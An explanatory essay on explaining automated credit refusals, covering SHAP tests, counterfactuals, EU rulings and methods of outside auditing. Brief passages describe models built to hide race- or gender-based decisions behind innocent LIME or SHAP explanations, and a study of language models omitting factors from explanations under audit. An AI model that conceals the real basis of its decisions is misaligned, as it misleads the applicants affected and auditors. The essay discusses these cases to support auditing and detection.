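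Some tools did well in both tests, for simple and complex models alike. They all used SHAP and selected the features with the largest positive values, which are the features that most raised the predicted probability of default. LIME, and versions of SHAP that ignored the sign of the values, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Some tools did no better than choosing features at random.

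Ignoring the sign of a feature's attribution is a basic mistake when choosing reasons for refusing credit. Suppose late payments raise an applicant's predicted probability of default by five percentage points, while her long credit history lowers it by eight. A tool that ranks features by absolute value will put her credit history first, and the lender will give her a reason that counted in her favour.

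The four features also seemed to matter more in one test than in the other. Most applicants who resembled a refused applicant on those features would have been refused as well. But people with similar late payments often have similar debts and credit limits too, so this test partly measures the effect of features the tool did not name. When the researchers changed only the four features, the predicted probability of default fell by much less. A complex model's prediction depends on many features, and no four of them have much effect on their own.

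Tools that did well in these tests also tended to identify the same features. All of them were versions of SHAP, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among unrelated methods would be. It is also little evidence of whether one tool would give the same result on a second run.

Much of the remaining disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. A complex model may have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. If each adds 0.02 to the predicted risk and low income adds 0.03, income is the largest single feature, but late mortgage payments together add 0.06. Grouping also helps when two tools seem to disagree only because they pick different versions of the same problem. Lenders often group features this way even for simple models, so the choice of groups also affects the stated reasons.

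The tools were less successful at showing applicants how to get approved. Blattner and Spiess asked the companies to find, for each of the 3,000 applicants, a feasible set of changes that would lead to approval within 12 months. They told the companies which features could change in that time and how much they usually changed. One company took the four changeable features with the largest positive SHAP values and improved them in equal steps until the model approved the applicant. If this required larger changes than any in the data, the company reported no feasible path.

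For complex models, the proposed changes were often not enough unless the companies changed many features or made unrealistically large changes. Changing groups of related features together was more plausible, but the researchers still could not tell what would happen in practice. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card with a personal loan improves one feature and worsens another.

These results support using SHAP to find candidate reasons, as long as the lender keeps the sign of each SHAP value and considers related features together. They do not show that the notices people receive are accurate. The study did not test how lenders turn features into the standard reasons that applicants read, a step that may condense hundreds of features into four short phrases, because the data provider required the researchers to hide some feature names and few of the companies perform this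 step. Blattner and Spiess also note that their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders' own models do.

### What the stated reasons assume about an applicant's life

Even an accurate reason for refusing credit can be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues call both principal reasons and counterfactuals "feature-highlighting explanations" because both mention some features and withhold the rest. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful.

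One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and five for every year in the current job, and requires 60 points for approval. An applicant with an income of $45,000 and two years in his job has 55 points. The lender could truthfully tell him that he would have been approved with an income of $50,000.

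| What he does | Income | Years in the job | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $45,000 | 2 | 55 | refusal |
| Takes a better-paid job | $52,000 | 0 | 52 | refusal |
| Stays a year and gets a small raise | $46,000 | 3 | 61 | approval |

If the applicant changes jobs, he exceeds the income target but ends up with fewer points than before. If he stays in his current job, he gets the loan without coming near the target. The explanation fails because it relies on the unstated assumption that his time in the job stays constant. He may not know that the lender considers this.

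The explanations also assume that the data can show how different features compare. One lender's data may make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, while another's may make it $10,000. Nora's case had the same problem, because the spread of incomes and savings determined which change was nearest. Barocas and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is how much money, time or effort a change would require from the applicant. This differs between people, and a lender can rarely know it.

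They add that the features hardest to change may be the most important to disclose as principal reasons. One example is the age of Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's 65-year-old applicant.

A third assumption is that credit can be separated from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be badly advised to keep their current job for the sake of a credit score. A higher income has benefits well beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change would satisfy the lender sooner.

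Retraining a model can make a counterfactual's advice out of date, so Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating the counterfactual as a promise that the lender would have to keep even if its model changed. Models can also respond to a feature in more than one direction. If a model scores people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, an applicant given the reason "length of employment" cannot tell whether she has been in her job for too short or too long a time.

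A credit decision may also have more than two outcomes. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate may not learn how to qualify for a lower rate. The lender decides which outcome to explain, and could choose the rate that earns it the most.

The law requires an explanation to strengthen the applicant's position, but because the explanation is partial, the lender chooses what to tell her. Barocas and colleagues regard this discretion as a new form of power. To tailor its advice honestly, a lender would have to learn about her health, family and plans, which would intrude on her privacy. If it instead let her test any change she liked, she might be able to reconstruct the model, and lenders are unlikely to allow that.

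They recommend that the law at least require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. In the scorecard example, the applicant would then know whether her shortfalls were measured against people who had barely passed or against all applicants. They also suggest considering a duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

Some of these objections apply more to counterfactuals than to US notices. A lender that lists "income" as a reason for refusal has not promised that any particular income will be enough. The notice avoids false advice largely because it offers no advice, so it must be useful in some other way.

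### The case for notices

A refusal notice can expose mistakes. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes these notices as part of a wider system that lets people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. An applicant who has always paid on time and receives the reason "delinquent credit obligations" has good grounds to suspect an error in her record, even if she doesn't know how much the factor counted or whether the lender will retrain its model. But lenders list only a few factors, and an unstable ranking could leave this one out, which would hide the mistake from her.

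Notices are also meant to educate. When Congress discussed the requirement in the 1970s, it expected people to benefit from learning, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or already had too much debt. Reasons can serve this purpose without stating targets, and in the experiments with career advisers, such reasons compared well with a single counterfactual.

The advantage for lenders is that they can give reasons without publishing the model or using only simple ones. Knight (2024) nevertheless argues that existing law could force lenders to give up new kinds of credit model, with little benefit to consumers. Some of these models use factors with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and a notice about such factors seems unlikely to educate anyone. He therefore favours lighter rules for notices.

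Lenders would predict defaults less accurately if they gave up complex models. In the FinRegLab tests, the XGBoost model ranked a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. But the same tests weaken the argument that lenders have to choose between predicting accurately and giving reasons, since the better SHAP tools found relevant features in both kinds of model. The tests give more support to Knight's doubts about whether applicants could use the information to get approved.

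### An explanation of a €10 phone contract

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency that calculates the score therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that another company refused the customer. The judgment did not settle how much the agency has to explain.

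The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK asked for an explanation. The agency gave her a score and stated that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision declined to require more information.

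CK went back to court, this time in Vienna. A court-appointed expert recommended that the agency disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

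The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which data it used and how it arrived at the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The agency must explain the system even if it is complex.

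The judges also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The CJEU left it to the national court to assess whether an explanation is sufficient. It did not make counterfactuals compulsory or decide that any true counterfactual would do. Nora's bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been 40, but the judgment does not settle whether the bank would also have to mention savings of 20, or how a company should choose between a small change and a feasible one. The phrase "the extent" suggests more than a single example, since one approved alternative does not show how the result varies with the data. Perhaps a short table of changes and their results would satisfy the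 wording better than one sentence.

The explanation CK received appeared to contradict the decision. The CJEU held that if the actual assessment differed from the result the agency had sent her, the agency must explain the difference. Even a carefully chosen counterfactual would be worthless to her if it came from a model that was not used for the refusal.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. Austrian law supported this position because it generally excluded access to personal data if access would reveal a business secret.

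The CJEU rejected such a general exclusion. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but a company can't use that protection to withhold all information. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert had requested.

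This lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the underlying calculation. The US commentary offers a different protection and lets the lender choose the reasons by any of several acceptable methods. But a judge who receives a formula does not automatically know how the system treats thousands of other people, and finding out may require an outside audit that can run the model on new cases.

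The two laws also apply to different refusals. In the United States, a bank must give its reasons even if an employee made the decision without software. The GDPR right discussed in CK's case depends on automated processing, although after SCHUFA a company cannot avoid it just by having one firm calculate the score and another make the final decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

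Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score and then made the final decision. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

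"Main elements" is unclear in much the same way as "principal reasons". The article does not specify a reference population or a method for selecting the elements. In the scorecard example, a bank that compared the applicant with all applicants could therefore still list credit history first, while a bank that used applicants near the pass mark would list income first.

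## Checking a company's explanations from outside

In both the US and the EU, the company that made a decision also writes the explanation. How well anyone else can check it depends on how many decisions they see and whether they can run the model themselves.

### What one customer can detect

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest company to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that a single customer with one explanation cannot detect the lie, even if the explanation must fit the customer's data and the decision.

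Whatever decision a customer receives, some model that uses only permitted features would have made the same one, and the company can explain that model instead of its own. Such a model is easy to find. Every model that uses only permitted features has an opposite, which accepts everyone the first refuses and refuses everyone it accepts, so exactly one of the two agrees with the decision the customer received.

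Suppose a bank refuses everyone over 60, but tells a 62-year-old with an income of 30 that it requires an income of 40. To disprove this, she would need to find a 45-year-old whom the bank approved and who matches her in everything except age. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. One pair proves that the company used a feature it did not admit to using, but failing to find one does not rule this out.

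To see how common these pairs are, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four features as forbidden. They then gave each of 50 applicants the forbidden features of the other 49 and counted how often the decision changed.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 |
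| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 |

The last column is calculated from the rates as ln(0.01)/ln(1 − rate). Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, because theirs are for a 99.9% chance rather than 99%. Either way, a customer would have to submit many invented applications, and the company could block her. The rates varied a lot between networks, so a model that relies heavily on a forbidden feature would be easier to catch.

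### Customers who pool their explanations

Customers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many customers this would take. Their auditor sees the features, decision and explanation for each of n people drawn at random from the population, but cannot choose new inputs or run the model.

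In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model inside it. Nora's anchor has this form. Its region is all applicants with incomes below 40 and savings below 20, and its rule is that the bank refuses them. The auditor checks the rule against the decisions for other people in the region:

local loss = share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree

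The auditor chooses the largest acceptable loss, γ, and estimates how many of the company's explanations reach or exceed it.

This works well for Nora's anchor because it covers half the applicants, so a pool of 100 people would contain about 50 from the region. If the rule were wrong for 10% of the people there, the chance of seeing no exceptions among 50 would be 0.5%. But if a rule covered one applicant in 10,000, the same check would need a pool of about 500,000.

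Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the size of the region is the main obstacle in general. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that the company's explanations use. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the pool is no larger than:

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two errors that the auditor tolerates in the estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The proof uses models that look identical to the auditor until several people from the same region are in the pool. A second theorem describes a procedure that succeeds with a pool of roughly this size, ignoring constants and logarithms:

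1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the two tolerated errors. When they are small, the number of people in both results grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

More features usually mean smaller regions, because each feature can exclude people. If each feature excludes half of the population, independently of the others, a region with two features covers a quarter of people, one with ten covers one in 1,024, and one with 20 covers about one in a million.

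Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also construct an example in which small regions are unavoidable. The population lies on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. Each explanation applies a linear rule within a ball around the person it concerns. For a person on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features.

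| Features | Largest share in the region | Pool needed for 50 people in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 150 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 4,050 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | about 58 billion |

With 20 features, the pool would have to be larger than the world's population. But real credit data do not lie on spheres, and the general lower bound is for the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people without access to a model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. They accept that explanations such as anchors can be audited when there are few features, though a company that passed the audit could still mislead people in other ways.

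SHAP does not fit the framework, because its values come with no region or rule. If the bank tells Nora that her income contributed −0.6, that implies nothing about any other applicant, so the bank's decisions about other people cannot contradict it.

### When explanation methods disagree

An auditor who can run the model could try a second explanation method and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if the top features, their order or their direction differed. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

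Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. On COMPAS, which has only seven features, they calculated exact Shapley values. The remaining disagreement therefore comes mostly from differences between the methods, unlike SHAP's variation between runs.

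For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

The plain gradient did consistently agree with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs disagreed with each other, probably because only the second pair accounts for the size of the feature's value. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they used the same segments. Two methods may therefore agree only because they make similar comparisons.

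In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date and its reputation for working well on tabular data. They also considered how well the explanation matched their intuition, though, as with heatmaps, an explanation can do that and still be false.

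Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model. The study's often-quoted figure that 86% had no principled approach refers to the first two groups, which are 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make explanations less confusing for developers, but it would not help an outside auditor much, because methods can agree on a misleading explanation.

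### Scoring explanations without a known answer

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose between conflicting explanations. It objects to the two usual kinds of score, one of which compares the explanation with a supposedly correct answer, such as the weights of a linear model. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, several common scores of this kind give a perfect result to any explanation that assigns both features positive values and the first a larger one. The same explanation would also score perfectly for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, even though that model's two features matter almost equally.

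The other kind of score measures how much the output changes when the features named in the explanation are replaced with other values. It has the same weakness as the deletion and insertion scores for heatmaps, because the result depends on the replacement values.

Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k cases in the data most similar to the case being explained on those features. It then predicts the model's output for that case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The explanation scores well if the prediction is right, and the score for a dataset is the share of correct predictions.

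Suppose Nora's bank has 100 applicants. Fifty have her income and savings, 30 have the values (50, 5), and 20 have the same values as Paul. The table shows AXE's predictions when the explanation names one feature and the neighbours are all the applicants with the same value for that feature.

| Applicant | Model's decision | Prediction from income | Prediction from savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (30, 5) | refusal | refusal (50 of 70 neighbours) | refusal (50 of 80) |
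| Paul (30, 25) | approval | refusal (50 of 70) | approval (all 20) |
| (50, 5) | approval | approval (all 30) | refusal (50 of 80) |

AXE correctly ranks savings above income for Paul, and income above savings for the applicant at (50, 5). It cannot distinguish between the two for Nora, which is reasonable because either one could have got her the loan.

The method does not require running the model on new inputs, so customers could use it by pooling the decisions they received. It also works better with many features, because it requires finding people who are similar on only a few of them. But it tests whether the named features are enough to predict the decision, which is easier to check than what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's test covers.

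A feature can predict a decision without influencing it. If a model uses only income, and everyone in one postcode has a high income, an explanation based on the postcode could score as well as one based on income. The score also depends on which cases are in the dataset and on the choice of n and k.

The follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tests whether AXE can expose misleading explanations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways. The researchers used models that decided by race or gender but were built to make LIME or SHAP name a harmless feature. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature.

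AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten tests, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77 for the misleading ones. A score based on changing the most important features failed in three tests, and one based on changing the least important features failed in seven. These tests were easy for AXE because the models used only one feature on realistic inputs. Finding the right explanation would be harder for a model that combined race with 20 correlated features.

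### When the company and the customer want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a fault in a model and a doctor working with the model's supplier are in cooperative situations, and both want an informative explanation. The situation is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

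Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are supposed to help people trust a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that an explanation must be true to do any of these. But they argue that a complex model's decision has no single true reason, only many defensible explanations, and the company chooses among them.

A company can choose the explanation method and its settings. For a typical complex model on the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a company has many to choose from even if it uses only one counterfactual generator.

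The company also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they agreed. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

Finally, a company that selects the comparison data can make a sensitive feature look unimportant. An outside examiner would find it hard to object to any of these choices, because each can be reasonable by itself.

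Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations in adversarial situations are at best of little use and at worst harmful, because they can make an arbitrary decision look justified. They add that an examiner who can run the model does not need the company's explanations and should test the decisions directly.

This is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination, but less so for the person who was refused. Nora cannot run the bank's model, and a stated reason may be her only clue that the bank has recorded her income wrongly. An examiner can also check some explanations even though there is no single correct one. For example, one run of the model is enough to find out whether "The bank would have approved you with an income of 40" is true.

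### Fixing the method in advance

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to take some of these choices away from the company. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the model's weights but ties the bank to them. It can commit to the settings of the explanation method in the same way. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer check that the bank calculated the explanation correctly with the committed model, without seeing the model.

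The system uses versions of LIME. To prevent the bank from picking a convenient seed, the bank commits to one random number, the customer sends another, and the program uses their sum to generate the altered copies. For neural networks with standard LIME, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed 0.12 seconds to check it.

The proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the procedure was good. The bank could still commit to a model it had trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. A similar system for SHAP could hold the background sample fixed, but it would not settle which reference to use.

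An auditor with limited time also has to decide which features to check. If she checks only those the explanation names, a company can avoid scrutiny by leaving one out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends using a small share of the checks on features chosen without regard to the explanation. For example, an auditor who picks two of 20 features at random has a 10% chance of testing any particular hidden one. Over many decisions, a company that hides a feature runs a serious risk of having it tested. Tests of five language models on four benchmarks were consistent with this reasoning, but the models followed the incentive reliably only when it was spelled out to them, and companies may respond differently.

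### Testing the model and its outcomes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see more access to the model as the only way forward. An examiner with such access can take a real application, change the applicant's sex and run the model again, rather than having to find two similar people in the data. Le Merrer and Trédan's experiment worked this way, and someone who can query the model freely could easily test the 107 to 1,704 pairs it required.

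Changing one feature does not reveal indirect discrimination. A model that never sees an applicant's sex could still penalise part-time work, which may be more common among women. An examiner can look for this by comparing outcomes between groups. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has promoted a rule of thumb for hiring that a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the comparison group's.

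Suppose a bank approves 50% of men and 35% of women. The women's approval rate is 70% of the men's, which is below 80%. With 1,000 randomly chosen applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 11 to 19 points. This sample size is enough whether the model has two features or 200, whereas the pool needed to check local explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The test requires only the decisions and each applicant's sex, not access to the model.

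But a gap does not show why the groups differ. The men in the example might have higher incomes, and whether that justifies the gap is partly a legal question. Equal approval rates can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out which legal requirements an examiner can check by querying a model.

An examiner who also has the source code and training data can retrain the model and check that the company used its explanation method properly. Bordt and colleagues argue that even then she could not say which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

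### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wants to avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. She argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could seriously harm society. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It argues that developers should always try to build an equally accurate interpretable model, and that most do not try.

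The model that refused Nora is interpretable in this sense. Anyone who can read its rule, "an income of at least 40 or savings of at least 20", can work out the decision for every applicant without choosing alternatives for comparison.

Complex models are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note, and this is the usual objection to using interpretable ones. But their own results show little evidence of this. On COMPAS, a logistic regression and a neural network both classified 84% of test cases correctly. On German Credit, the logistic regression scored 74% and the neural network 70%, although with only 200 test cases this difference could be due to chance. Both datasets are small, and in FinRegLab's tests on much larger credit files, XGBoost predicted defaults clearly better than logistic regression. A more carefully designed interpretable model might have closed some of that gap.

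People can also miss errors in a readable model. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, and see them as the only option if society will not allow the company any discretion. But they warn that requiring such models could hold back innovation, and they knew of no research on how interpretable models perform when the company and the customer have opposing interests. A bank could also keep a simple model secret, leaving its customers still dependent on the explanations it chose to give them.
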